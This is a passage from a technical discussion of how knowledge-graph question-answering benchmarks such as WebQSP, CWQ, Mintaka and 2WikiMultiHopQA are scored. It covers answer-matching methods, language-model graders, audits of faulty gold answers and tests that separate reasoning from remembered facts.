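Their own procedure splits each response into separate answers at commas, spaces or line breaks, normalises them, and compares them with the set of correct answers. That suits their experiments, most of which replace names with random numbers. With real names, splitting at spaces would cut "John Lennon" in two, and splitting at commas would separate John Cecil's name from his title. A tester can avoid this by asking the model to put each final answer on its own line and scoring only those lines.

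### Correct answers in other words

The looser test does address a real problem. If a model writes "The founder was Bernd Eichinger", exact match gives it 0. Zhang and colleagues found many correct answers that exact match would reject even without a surrounding sentence. One WebQSP question asks what the Australian dollar is called, and its gold answer is "AUD". Another asks where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, and its gold answer is "Mobile". Exact match rejects both "Australian dollar" and "Mobile, Alabama". Word-level F1 gives the second answer 67%, but the first still gets 0 because it shares no word with "AUD". Searching for the gold answer inside the text also accepts only the second.

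The penalty varies between conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on questions they had generated from Wikidata, first closed-book and then with the facts needed for each question. They scored the answers by exact match, and again with a language model that could accept other wordings.

| GPT-4o | Exact match | Other wordings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| With the supporting facts | 82.5% | 84.9% |
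| Apparent benefit of the facts | 37.2 points | 30.7 points |

Accepting other wordings of an answer adds 8.9 points when the model answers closed-book, but only 2.4 when it is given the facts. This is probably because the facts contain the names exactly as Wikidata writes them, and the model copies them. If so, about 6.5 points of the apparent benefit of evidence come from matching Wikidata's wording, not from getting more answers right. Measurements of what retrieval adds should therefore use a scoring method that accepts alternative names in both conditions.

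The simplest such method is an alias list. Wikidata stores alternative names for many entities, so a program can look up the gold entity and accept any of its names. Ho and colleagues originally gave only one name for each entity in the evidence for 2WikiMultiHopQA. They later added a file of aliases, a new scoring program and Wikidata identifiers for many questions. The additions cover all the compositional and inference questions, but only the comparison questions that involve countries or citizenship.

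Alias matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Unlike word-level F1, it also distinguishes the two Earls of Exeter. But it can only accept names that someone has entered, and it doesn't help with full sentences or with gold answers in a form people wouldn't use. In another dataset that Zhang and colleagues examined, for example, the gold answer for the Earth's diameter is "1.2742e+07", which people would write as 12,742 kilometres. Two entities can also share an alias, so a match does not prove that the answer refers to the right one.

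### Grading by a language model

A language model can grade answers that aliases do not cover. The tester gives it the question, the gold answer and the prediction, and asks whether the prediction is correct. Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini this way, but only after exact match has failed, which saves money and gives the grader fewer chances to make a mistake.

The most relevant evidence on such graders comes from Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. They had eight language models answer questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and two other reading datasets, and judged 1,288 of the answers by hand. They then measured the correlation between each scoring method and the human judgments, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

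| Scoring method | Average correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Word-level F1, counting 50% or more as correct | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as grader | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as grader | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as grader | 0.85 |

The graders are clearly better than exact match, though the figure for exact match is probably too low. In the hand-judged sample, none of Llama 3.1 70B's answers exactly matched the gold answer, but on the larger sets of questions it scored 61% by exact match on one dataset and 34% on another. A random sample would almost certainly have included some matches, so this one seems to contain too many of the answers that exact match handles badly.

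The choice of scoring method can also change which model scores higher. On about 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, excluding yes/no questions, the small model Gemma 2 9B scored 52.7% by exact match and Qwen 2 72B scored 33.1%. With Qwen 2.5 72B as grader, the scores were 68.6% and 78.5%. Exact match had mostly measured whether the models gave their answers in the expected form. Llama 3.3 70B, a grader from neither model's family, ranked them in the same order as the Qwen grader, and Ho, Huang and colleagues found little sign of models favouring their own answers.

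Agreement between Qwen 2.5 72B and the human judges depended on the type of answer. The correlation was 0.90 for numbers, 0.86 for names, and 0.77 for places, the most common type in the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. It was only 0.35 for occupations, mainly because the grader was too lenient with lists. For example, the gold answer for the profession shared by Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton was "actor". The grader accepted a model's answer of "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", but the human judge did not.

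Grading instructions can be lenient in the same way. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) includes a grading prompt for multi-hop questions that accepts any prediction matching at least one item in the list of gold answers. This works when the items are different names for one person, but for the Beatles question it makes the grader equivalent to Hits@Any while using more compute.

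Other graders are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested GPT-4o on legal questions, and its grader agreed with human judges on 88.3% of answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the grader rejected an answer that people accepted, so GPT-4o scored 62.1% with the grader and 72.0% with the human judges. Grading with newer models still doesn't always match human judgments. *SciEGQA* (2025) used a majority vote of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, to grade answers about scientific documents, and the vote matched human judgments on 184 of 200.

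Both are a different kind of question from those in WebQSP or Mintaka, where answers are shorter and grading is probably easier. A tester should still judge a sample of answers by hand, for each question type, and count the two kinds of error separately. If the grader rejects a share *m* of the right answers and accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, a model whose true score is *s* will appear to score

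*o* = *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*, which gives *s* = (*o* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

In *Beyond Case Law*, *m* is 15% and *f* is about 3%, so the formula corrects the grader's 62.1% to 72.0%. The correction's accuracy depends on the sample, and a model that writes in a different style needs new values of *m* and *f*.

### The joint score of 2WikiMultiHopQA

All of these methods look only at the answer. Ho and colleagues combine it with the supporting sentences and evidence triples in a joint score. They compute precision and recall for each part, over words for the answer and over sets for the other two, and multiply them:

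joint precision = precision(answer) · precision(sentences) · precision(triples)
joint recall = recall(answer) · recall(sentences) · recall(triples)
joint F1 = 2 · joint precision · joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Joint exact match is 1 only if all three parts match exactly.

Suppose a model correctly names the 5th Earl of Exeter. It lists three supporting sentences, including the two gold ones, and gives two evidence triples, one of which is right. Its precision is 1 for the answer, 2/3 for the sentences and 1/2 for the triples, so its joint precision is 1/3. Its recall is 1 for the answer, 1 for the sentences and 1/2 for the triples, so its joint recall is 1/2. The joint F1 is therefore 40%, even though the answer is correct. If both triples were wrong, the joint F1 would be 0.

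Multiplication makes the joint score strict. This is useful for checking whether the model found the right path, since a correct answer with no correct triples earns nothing. But small errors also compound, so a model with 90% precision and recall on every part gets a joint F1 of only 73%. NA-Reviewer, a system from 2021, matched 76.7% of the answers exactly but had a joint exact match of 52.8%. A low joint score may also come from a triple that uses another name for an entity or relation, so the joint score should always appear next to the scores for the three parts.

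### Which score to use

| Type of question | Suitable score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One entity, such as the founder of La La Land's distributor | Exact match with aliases, then a grader for answers that fail | Word-level F1 gives credit for similar names |
| Yes/no, or a choice between two named options | Exact match on a final answer that the model gives separately | Searching the whole response finds both options |
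| Count, date or measurement | Equal values, after converting number words and units | "Twelve" fails against "12", and "2" matches part of "12" |
| List, such as Robert Pattinson's films | Set precision, recall and F1, with aliases | Hits@1 and Hits@Any ignore missing answers, and Hits@Any also ignores extra ones |
| Any 2WikiMultiHopQA question, when the path matters | Joint F1, with the score for each part | Differences in wording look like errors in the path |

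WebQSP mixes questions that have one answer with questions that have dozens, so it needs both the first and the fourth row. Hits@1 is still a fair choice for a system that actually ranks its answers and whose users need only one. If users instead want every film Pattinson has made, recall matters most, and precision indicates how many wrong titles they would have to remove.

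## Wrong, missing and outdated answers in the datasets

Every scoring rule compares a model's answer with the gold answer, so an error in the gold answer can cause a correct response to be marked wrong. Researchers who checked samples of WebQSP and CWQ by hand found faults in about half of the items. Yet several systems score above 90% on WebQSP, which looks impossible if half of its answers are wrong.

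### The audit of WebQSP and CWQ

In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang and colleagues examined more than 1,000 questions and their answers from 16 datasets. They drew 100 test questions from WebQSP, 300 from CWQ and 60 from each of the others. Two annotators with experience in the field reviewed each item independently, then discussed and settled any disagreements. They checked whether the gold answer was correct, whether the question was clear and appropriate, and whether the stored query, if there was one, matched the question.

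They judged 52% of the WebQSP items and 49.3% of the CWQ items to be correct. The other datasets ranged from 20% for MetaQA, a set of questions about films, to 98.7% for FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions. The audit did not cover Mintaka or 2WikiMultiHopQA. The faults were of several kinds:

| Fault | Question | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA? (WebQSP) | The gold answer, 1984, is the year of his debut |
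| Outdated answer | Who is the president of Peru now? (WebQSP) | The gold answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016 |
| Incomplete answer | The British coat of arms has which heraldic supporters included? (GraphQuestions) | The gold answer lists the lion but not the unicorn |
| Ambiguous question | What does George Wilson do for a living? (WebQSP) | The gold answer is "American football player", but the name also belongs to other athletes and to a character in *The Great Gatsby* |
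| Unanswerable question | What to do today in Atlanta with kids? (WebQSP) | It has no factual answer |

Missing answers in a dataset's gold list, its list of accepted answers, affect each score differently. If the correct answer is "lion and unicorn" but the gold list contains only "lion", a model that gives the full answer has a set precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. A model that answers only "unicorn" gets zero under every scoring rule. A gold list can also be too long. For "What was the book written by Charles Darwin?", WebQSP has 153 gold answers, of which only 94 are different. Naming any one of them earns full marks for Hits@1, but a model that lists 20 different ones has a recall of only 21%.

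CWQ has further faults that probably arose when its builders extended the WebQSP questions. One item asks for the time zone of the place where the time zone is Central Western. Its gold answers are "Parliamentary system", "Constitutional monarchy" and "Federal monarchy", which would suit a question about the government of Australia, where one time zone is Central Western. Most likely, the program replaced "Australia" with a description, as it was meant to, and the rewording then dropped the part about government.

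### How far to trust the 52%

A sample of 100 is small. The standard error of a share *p* in a sample of *n* items is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.52 × 0.48/100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The true figure for the WebQSP test set is therefore probably between about 42% and 62%, a range of two standard errors either side of the estimate. For CWQ, the larger sample narrows the range to about 44–55%. The audit cannot show which dataset is worse, but even the upper ends of these ranges are very low for an answer key.

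Zhang and colleagues attribute the 48% of WebQSP questions that the annotators rejected to both inaccurate answers and poor questions, but they don't count the two separately. The annotators do not seem to have rejected questions for being too easy. They accepted 98.7% of FreebaseQA, even though the paper criticises its questions as simple lookups, 90% of which GPT-4o could answer without a graph. Ambiguous and unanswerable questions apparently did count against a dataset. Separate counts would help a tester, who can correct a wrong answer but has to remove an unanswerable question.

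Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. MetaQA's correctness is 20% in the table of results but 25% in the text. FreebaseQA's 98.67% is impossible with 60 items, since 59 correct items would be 98.33%. The paper gives an average of 57% across the datasets, but the rows of its table average 55.9%. The WebQSP and CWQ figures correspond to whole numbers of items, 52 of 100 and 148 of 300.

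A few of the annotators' judgments are debatable too. They correct the year of Michael Jordan's return to 1995, but he also returned from a second retirement in 2001, so the question has two right answers. They also reject a CWQ question about the author of "Notes from My Travels 's husband" because they say no such book exists. *Notes from My Travels* is a real book by Angelina Jolie, so this is a reasonable two-hop question despite its bad grammar. The gold answer, Brad Pitt, is correct because he was her husband in 2015, when Freebase became read-only.

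Other annotators might therefore accept more of WebQSP's answers, but they would still find some that are clearly wrong, such as "2005" for where Andy Murray started playing tennis.

### How systems score above 90% on WebQSP

*Paths-over-Graph* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports higher WebQSP scores than GraphWalker's 91.5%, reaching 93.9% with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 96.7% with GPT-4. Suppose the GPT-4 version answered every sound question correctly. If 52% of the questions are sound, it must also have matched the gold answer on 93% of the faulty ones to reach 96.7% (0.447/0.48). If 62% are sound, the figure is 91% (0.347/0.38). On either estimate, it would have matched nearly all of the labels that the auditors would reject.

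The main reason is probably that the system reads the same graph that produced the labels. Paths-over-Graph collects the part of Freebase within three hops of the entities in the question, looks for paths that connect those entities, and has a language model choose among the paths and answer. Freebase still lists Ollanta Humala as president of Peru, so the answer is out of date but matches the label. Likewise, any fact that Freebase lacks is missing from both the gold answers and the evidence.

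The paper includes a nonsensical CWQ question, which asks which "Central Time Zone continent" the Falkland Islands belong to, although the islands are not in that time zone. The gold answer is "Americas". Paths-over-Graph found a path from the Central Time Zone through the Americas to the Falklands, produced the statement that "Americas is the Central Time Zone", and gave the expected answer. Tan, Xu and colleagues present this as an example of faithful reasoning. The reasoning does follow the graph, but a person who noticed the false premise would have objected to the question.

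Lenient scoring also helps systems pass. Tan, Xu and colleagues call their metric "exact match accuracy (Hits@1)", which normally requires only one of the gold answers, so a system can pass on the Darwin question with any of 94 answers. Scoring details can change a result noticeably. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) notes that its scores for ToG differ from the published ones because it evaluates answers differently.

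But leniency does not seem to be the whole explanation. *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) tested another graph-based system on a version of WebQSP and reported a Hits@1 of 86.6%, and a score of 86.8% when a language model graded the answers. On questions where the system's generated paths could run, Hits@1 was 80.2% and F1 was 78.8%. A system that follows the right path in the graph retrieves the whole list of answers, so requiring the whole list lowers its score only slightly. Neither comparison tests whether the gold answers are true, because all of these scores depend on them.

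A system trained on WebQSP or CWQ can also learn the habits of the people who labelled them. For "Where is JaMarcus Russell from?", an annotator could have chosen a city, a state or a country. After enough examples, a model learns that the label is usually a city. This may help explain the scores of RoG and GraphWalker, but Paths-over-Graph was not trained on these datasets. It could have learned these habits only from the few examples in its prompts, or if the datasets were in the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

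The 96.7% figure warrants some caution. Tan, Xu and colleagues report further experiments with GPT-3.5-Turbo on 500 questions from each dataset. The system again scores 93.9% on WebQSP, which is impossible with 500 questions, because 469 correct answers would give 93.8% and 470 would give 94.0%. It scores 81.4% on CWQ, the same as GPT-4's score in the main results, where GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 74.7%. Some of the figures must come from a different set-up than the one described.

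The paper also compares the relations on the system's paths with those in the stored queries. Only about 60% of the WebQSP questions that the system answered correctly had a path containing every relation in the query. In up to 14% of correct answers on the datasets examined, the graph paths were insufficient and the language model supplied the missing information from its own knowledge. A match with the gold answer is therefore weak evidence that the system followed the intended path.

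Old labels also distort comparisons between answering with and without the graph. A closed-book model that names Peru's current president is marked wrong, while the same model reading Freebase answers "Humala" and is marked right. Part of the graph's apparent benefit therefore comes from being out of date in the same way as the answer key. To measure this effect, a tester could remove questions that contain words such as "now" or ask about spouses, offices and other things that change, and see how much the gain shrinks.

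### Lists and missing facts in Mintaka

Mintaka's workers wrote their own answers, so its gold answers do not depend on what a graph contained, but they can still be incomplete. Sen and colleagues warn that when an answer has more than five entities, the gold list may be only a sample. For example, 23 cities have hosted the Summer Olympics. If the gold list has only five of them, a model that names all 23 has a precision of 5/23, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 36%. For such questions, a tester should score the count and ignore the list.

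Some answers have also become incomplete over time. "Which movie was directed by Denis Villeneuve and stars Timothee Chalamet?" had one answer, *Dune*, when Mintaka came out in 2022. Since 2024, *Dune: Part Two* is also correct. Other answers can change at any time, such as the Studio Ghibli film with the lowest score on Rotten Tomatoes. Without stored queries, nobody can update these answers automatically.

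Mintaka's 97% agreement on answers measures whether workers matched a name to the same Wikidata page, not whether the answer was correct. If the person who wrote a question had named the wrong quarterback, other workers could still have agreed perfectly on that player's page. Sen and colleagues describe no step in which a second person answered the question independently.

Agreement on the entities in the questions was lower. For the 12,819 entities that workers had not yet linked elsewhere in the dataset, two annotators agreed 68% of the time, and a third raised this to 78%. The team checked the remaining 22%, about 2,800 entities, themselves. For another 15,075, the program could suggest a link from an earlier answer with the same name, and agreement reached 98% after two annotators. Some of the higher agreement may come from workers accepting the suggestion instead of searching. Wrong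 links most affect systems that start their search from the marked entity.

Graph coverage, meaning whether the graph holds the facts needed to reach the answer, is a separate problem. The path figures that Sen and colleagues report, 62% within one hop and 97% within two, give only an upper bound on it. If Wikidata holds a chain of facts that answers a question, there must be a path from the question to the answer. But a path can exist when some of the necessary facts are missing, so

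share of questions the graph can answer ≤ share of questions with a path.

The answer to the Mintaka question "Which member of the Red Hot Chili Peppers appeared in Point Break?" is Anthony Kiedis, and a link from the band to its singer is enough to count as a one-hop path. That path would exist even if Wikidata did not list him in the film's cast, but then no one could tell from the graph which member was in the film. For the Studio Ghibli question, Wikidata may link the studio to the right film, *Earwig and the Witch*, but lack the review scores needed to compare it with the studio's other films.

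The bound becomes looser as the number of hops grows. For example, the United States appears in 1,495 Mintaka questions, and very many people and places are within two hops of it. Many of those paths would exist whatever the question was about. The figures also cover only questions with linked entities, and 28% of Mintaka's answers are yes or no, numbers, dates or other text.

To measure the real coverage, a tester can write Wikidata queries for 100 randomly chosen questions and count how many return the gold answer. Examining the failures would also show whether the facts are missing or the gold answer is wrong.

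### When text and graph disagree in 2WikiMultiHopQA

In 2WikiMultiHopQA, the Wikipedia text sometimes doesn't state a fact recorded in Wikidata, such as Rakel Dink's marriage to Hrant Dink. This happens because the program treated the first sentence containing the name it was looking for as a statement of the fact. Ho and colleagues added rules to catch mismatches and manually checked cases where the two entities had similar names, but 8 of 100 sampled questions still had a mismatch.

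With a sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 4% to 15%. The sample also came from the training set. The test set contains only questions that a single-hop model got wrong, and a model is more likely to fail when the text does not state the fact. The mismatch rate in the test set may therefore be higher than 8%.

Human scores on the test questions are consistent with this. Three graduate students answered each of 100 questions, with an average score of 80.7%. Taking the best answer to each question gave 91.0%, which Ho and colleagues treat as an upper bound on human performance. None of the three answers matched the gold answer on the other nine questions. Differences in wording explain little of this shortfall, because the upper bound rises only to 91.8% under F1, which gives partial credit. Ho and colleagues suggest that mismatches made some questions unanswerable.

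A model can still answer these questions correctly, because the marriage may have been in its training data or because Hrant Dink may be the only plausible name it finds in the paragraph. A score above 91% is therefore possible, but the last few points may reflect memory or guessing more than reading.

Ho and colleagues planned to improve the next version by listing typical phrases for each relation, such as "son of" and "his mother" for the relation "mother", and checking that the sentence contains one. They later added aliases and identifiers, which solve the problem of entities with several names but not that of summaries that omit a needed fact, such as Rakel Dink's, which doesn't mention her marriage.

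The same problem affects newer datasets that combine Wikidata and Wikipedia. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from InfoSeek, a set of questions about images. The gold answer, taken from Wikidata, is a range of 112 to 158 days, while the Wikipedia article supplied as evidence gives 131. The paper repairs such items by changing the answer to fit the evidence, and removes items whose evidence supports no answer. Someone could do the same with the 2WikiMultiHopQA test set, though checking its 12,576 questions would take a lot of work.

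### KGQAGen and the limits of checking by query

Zhang and colleagues respond to the faults they found with KGQAGen, a program that writes new questions from Wikidata and checks the answers. It works as follows:

1. The program picks a starting entity from Wikipedia's list of important topics and collects about 15 of its neighbours in the graph.
2. GPT-4.1 judges whether these facts are enough for a clear question that needs at least two hops. If not, it names the entities worth exploring, and the program adds some of their neighbours.
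3. Once there are enough facts, GPT-4.1 writes a question, its answers, the supporting triples and a SPARQL query.
4. The program runs the query on Wikidata and keeps the question if the results match the answers exactly. If they differ, a smaller model revises the query up to three times. The program discards the question if they still differ.

One resulting question asks which person born in Oberlauda founded the International Volapük Academy and was nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize. The answer is Johann Martin Schleyer. The program produced 15,451 questions from 16,000 starting entities, and the 10,787 that passed the check make up KGQAGen-10k. The team reviewed 300 of these by the same procedure as in the audit and judged 289 correct, or 96.3%. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 94% and 98%.

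That is far better than 52%, but the query check alone cannot explain the difference, because Yih and colleagues also obtained WebQSP's gold answers by running queries. A query returns whatever the graph contains, so running one does not show whether the graph is correct or whether the query matches the question.

Both kinds of error are also common in other benchmarks. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found errors in 76 of the 121 examples with published reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, which tests how well models translate questions into database queries. One question was about utility patents, but its reference query also included other patents. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark built from knowledge graphs, attributes 35% of the errors in its questions to outdated or incorrect graph data, and 28% to descriptions that fit more than one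 entity.

KGQAGen's main advantage is probably that it writes each question from facts it has already found, whereas WebQSP's builders had to fit search queries, such as the one about Atlanta, to whatever Freebase contained. KGQAGen also uses a recent copy of Wikidata, and anyone can rerun its queries later to find answers that have changed. But the same model writes the question, answers and query, so it can make the same mistake in all three. The revision step also adjusts the query until its results match the proposed answers. The manual review is therefore better evidence of quality than the automatic check, although the dataset's builders did the review themselves.

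A question can have a correct answer and still not require several facts. Zhang and colleagues report that 98% of the questions require two to five hops, but anyone who knows that Schleyer founded the International Volapük Academy can answer one of them without using the other two clues.

The table gives accuracy on the 1,079 test questions, where other wordings of the correct answer also count. "Supporting facts" are the triples that KGQAGen stored with each question.

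| Language model | Closed-book | With a graph search | With the supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.9% | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.3% | 27.3% (RoG) | 73.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.3% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 51.4% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 51.8% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 59.0% (GCR, with Llama 3.1), 59.9% (ToG), 60.2% (Plan-on-Graph) | 84.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | – | – |

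In the table, Llama 2 7B with the right facts beat GPT-4o with any of the three graph searches, which shows that finding the facts was the main difficulty for these older systems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table does not show how hard the questions are for current ones.

GPT-4o's 84.9% accuracy also understates how often it could use the facts, because "accuracy" here is almost identical to recall, and a model loses credit for every item missing from a list. Its Hits@1 score with the supporting facts was 92.2%.

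### How label errors limit and blur scores

Suppose a share *e* of the gold answers is faulty. A model answers a share *t* of the sound questions correctly, and on the faulty ones it happens to match the gold answer a share *g* of the time. Its score is

*o* = (1 − *e*) · *t* + *e* · *g*.

A perfect model that never reproduced a faulty answer would have *t* = 1 and *g* = 0, so its score would be 1 − *e*. The error estimates above give these ceilings:

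| Dataset | Estimated share of faulty items | Ceiling for a model that never matches them |
|---|---|---|
| KGQAGen-10k | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | about 8% | about 92% |
| WebQSP | 48% | 52% |
| CWQ | 50.7% | 49.3% |

With the supporting facts, GPT-4o reaches a Hits@1 of 92.2% on KGQAGen-10k, only four points below the ceiling, which leaves little room to measure improvement. A score above 52% on WebQSP is consistent with the audit and means that *g* is well above zero, as one would expect of systems that read Freebase.

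Label errors also make differences between models look smaller. If one model correctly answers 90% of the sound WebQSP questions and another 80%, and neither ever matches a faulty answer, they will score 46.8% and 41.6%, a gap of about 5 points instead of 10.

Label errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and matches 50% of the faulty labels, while model B answers 85% correctly and matches 60%. If 48% of the labels are faulty (*e* = 0.48), A scores 70.8% and B scores 73.0%. B scores higher only because it matches more of the faulty labels.

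Small differences between strong systems are therefore hard to interpret. On WebQSP, Paths-over-Graph scores 2.8 points higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a difference of about 46 of the 1,639 test questions. Judging by the audit, roughly 790 of the 1,639 have some fault, so faulty questions could account for the whole difference. On KGQAGen-10k, Plan-on-Graph leads ToG by 0.3 points, or three questions, but about 40 of the test questions probably have wrong answers.

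More test questions would reduce the sampling error but not these label errors. To tell whether a small lead is real, a tester has to check gold answers by hand, starting with the questions that only one of the two systems got right. A sample of the questions that both failed is also worth checking, since one system may have given a correct answer that the dataset lacks. The checker should not see which system gave which answer, because many of these faults are matters of judgment.

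## Telling reasoning from remembered facts

A right answer does not show where the model got it, even when the answer key is correct. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly answered 90.4% of the trivia questions in FreebaseQA with no graph to search. A KG-RAG system built on GPT-4o could therefore score about 90% on FreebaseQA even if its search found nothing.

The easiest way to detect whether a model is answering from remembered facts is to ask it the questions without giving it the evidence. A tester who needs to know more can remove facts, change them, or use facts newer than the model.

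### Asking without evidence

Closed-book scores are also high on the three main datasets. GPT-4 reached a Hits@1 of 73.2% on WebQSP without the graph, according to *Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval* (2025), while systems that used the graph reached 81.8% to 86.2%. In later tests, o3-mini scored 77.4% on Mintaka from memory, and GLM-5.1's F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA ranged from 52% on compositional questions to 82% on comparisons.

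A low closed-book score does not always mean the model lacks the facts. On GrailQA, another Freebase benchmark, GPT-4's F1 was about 32%, against 87% for the best graph system. But when Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of GrailQA items, they judged only 30% to be correct. Part of the gap may therefore come from faulty gold answers that only a system reading Freebase would reproduce.

The closed-book test should use the same model that later receives the evidence. Many published baselines use old models. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (October 2026), for example, uses GPT-4o-mini for its no-retrieval baseline on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Newer models may remember much more. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on recalling the web addresses of pages that people were looking for. GPT-6 Astra's first suggestion was exactly right for 37.5% of 5,000 queries.

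That test also shows why a tester should switch off all tools or log their use. The GPT-6 models had file and shell tools and were told to use them only to read the task and write the answers. The Claude models did not search or run commands, according to their logs, but nobody kept the logs for GPT-6, so the same check isn't possible for those models.

The prompt can greatly change a model's closed-book score, meaning its score without retrieved text. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) tested a model this way on HotpotQA questions. The model got none of them right when the prompt discouraged guessing, but reached most of the full system's score with retrieval when the prompt pushed it to guess. A closed-book score therefore depends on how readily the model guesses as well as what it remembers, and the instructions about guessing should be the same with and without evidence.

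Some papers now routinely report scores both with and without outside information. *AgentHop* (2026) ran 19 models on the same 1,011 questions with and without tools. *MemOnce* (2026), which describes a system that stores long texts in compressed form, reports a score of 59.4% on HotpotQA questions, 39.8 points higher than the same model without the stored text. The model therefore answered about 20% of the questions without the text.

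A model that answers a question correctly closed-book, without being given the evidence, may still have reasoned by combining two facts it remembered separately. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) found that closed-book scores generally fall as the number of hops rises, and suggests that contamination, the overlap between test questions and training data, affects multi-hop questions less. But scores would also fall if models were combining remembered facts. For example, a model that knows 80% of single facts and always combines them correctly would answer 64% of two-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions (0.8² and 0.8⁴).

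A model that answers a question correctly closed-book does not necessarily rely on memory when it is given evidence. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) removed necessary facts from the evidence for WebQSP questions and gave the rest to seven open models. The models answered correctly from memory in at most 4.7% of cases. One of the seven was Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 47% and 51% on WebQSP in the closed-book tests by Wang and Yu and by Xu and colleagues. Differences in scoring between these papers are probably too small to explain the gap. Models seem to make much less use of memorized facts when a prompt contains other facts, even if those are insufficient. Subtracting the closed-book score from the score with evidence can therefore understate how much the model used the evidence.

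Some dataset builders delete the questions that models can answer from memory. For *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long texts, three models attempted 1,604 questions closed-book, and the builders flagged every question that at least two of them answered correctly. The paper warns that this filtering makes the same models' closed-book scores on the remaining questions too low. For example, if three models guess at random on yes/no questions, deleting those that at least two got right removes half the questions. Each model's score on the other half is 25% instead of 50%, with no change in what the models know. A fourth model that guesses would still score 50%, so testers should measure closed-book accuracy on the remaining questions with a model that wasn't used for filtering.

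Filtering out questions that models answer from memory also leaves a higher proportion of errors in the answer key. At the rates found in the audit, 100 WebQSP questions would include 52 sound and 48 faulty ones. If the models answered 30 of the sound questions from memory and matched none of the faulty labels, the filter would leave 70 questions, 69% of them faulty.

### Removing the direct fact

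A tester can also delete the triple that answers a question directly and leave other triples from which a system can infer the answer. For example, if the graph no longer lists Jaxon Bieber as Justin Bieber's brother, it may still list Jeremy Bieber as the parent of both. Earlier tests deleted triples at random or along the shortest path to the answer. This sometimes left no way to reach the answer, so a system could fail even if it was able to reason.

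Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark called BRINK to avoid this problem:

1. AMIE3, a successor to the AMIE program that Ho and colleagues used, searches a graph for rules, such as "if X has parent Z and Z has child Y, then X has sibling Y".
2. For each rule, the builders take up to 30 cases in which the graph contains both the premises and the conclusion. They delete the conclusion and keep the premises.
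3. GPT-4 writes a question about the deleted triple.
4. The builders collect every correct answer in the original graph, since a person may have several brothers.

The questions come from three graphs: 2,165 from Family, a synthetic graph of relatives; 5,449 from FB15k-237, a part of Freebase; and 34,651 from Wikidata5m, which has about 20 million triples from Wikidata. In most of the experiments, random numbers replace the names of people and things, so that a model cannot recall the answer.

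A system can get credit on such a question without inferring anything. The question "Who is 139's brother?" has four answers, and the builders deleted the triple for only one of them, number 205. Zhou and colleagues call 205 the hard answer and define

Hard Hits Rate = (share of questions where the system names the hard answer) / (share where it names any correct answer).

Zhou and colleagues tested six systems (RoG, GNN-RAG, ToG, G-Retriever, StructGPT and Plan-on-Graph) with the complete graph and with the reduced one. The Hard Hits Rate fell for every system on every graph. They also adapted a seventh system, Generate-on-Graph, and its figures show why the ordinary score is not enough. The last column is the product of the two before it.

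| Graph | Names any correct answer | Hard Hits Rate | Names the hard answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, complete | 60% | 96% | 58% |
| Family, reduced | 58% | 28% | 16% |
| FB15k-237, complete | 46% | 57% | 26% |
| FB15k-237, reduced | 20% | 23% | 5% |

On the Family graph, deleting the direct facts lowered the ordinary score by only two points, but the system named the hard answer about a quarter as often. Generate-on-Graph uses its language model to fill gaps in the graph from memory, which cannot work when people are identified only by numbers. The last column is also worth reporting for every system, because a ratio can make a weak system look strong. For example, a system that answers only 10 questions in 100, and names the hard answer in all 10, has a Hard Hits Rate of 100%.

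These drops prove that the systems depended on the direct triples, but not that the language models cannot reason. Zhou and colleagues sorted the failures and found that in about seven out of ten, the search had not retrieved any path that supported the answer. In the rest, the model had such a path and still answered wrongly. For example, one system retrieved a triple giving Penelope Wilton as Ian Holm's spouse, but answered "Who is Ian Holm's spouse?" with "Marriage".

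RoG and GNN-RAG had smaller drops than the systems that weren't trained on BRINK. Their training and test questions came from a random split of the same data, so the same rules could appear in both. They may have learned a template such as "a parent's other child is a sibling". Applying it counts as reasoning in the sense of following a learned routine, but it gives them an advantage over ToG and Plan-on-Graph, which used GPT-3.5-Turbo without further training. On symmetric relations such as "sibling", where the inference is simplest, Plan-on-Graph did better than RoG.

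### Likely conclusions and certain ones

Many of BRINK's deleted facts do not follow from the facts that remain. Zhou and colleagues call their rules "high-confidence", but the threshold was 0.3, where

confidence = (cases where the premises and the conclusion are in the graph) / (cases where the premises are in the graph).

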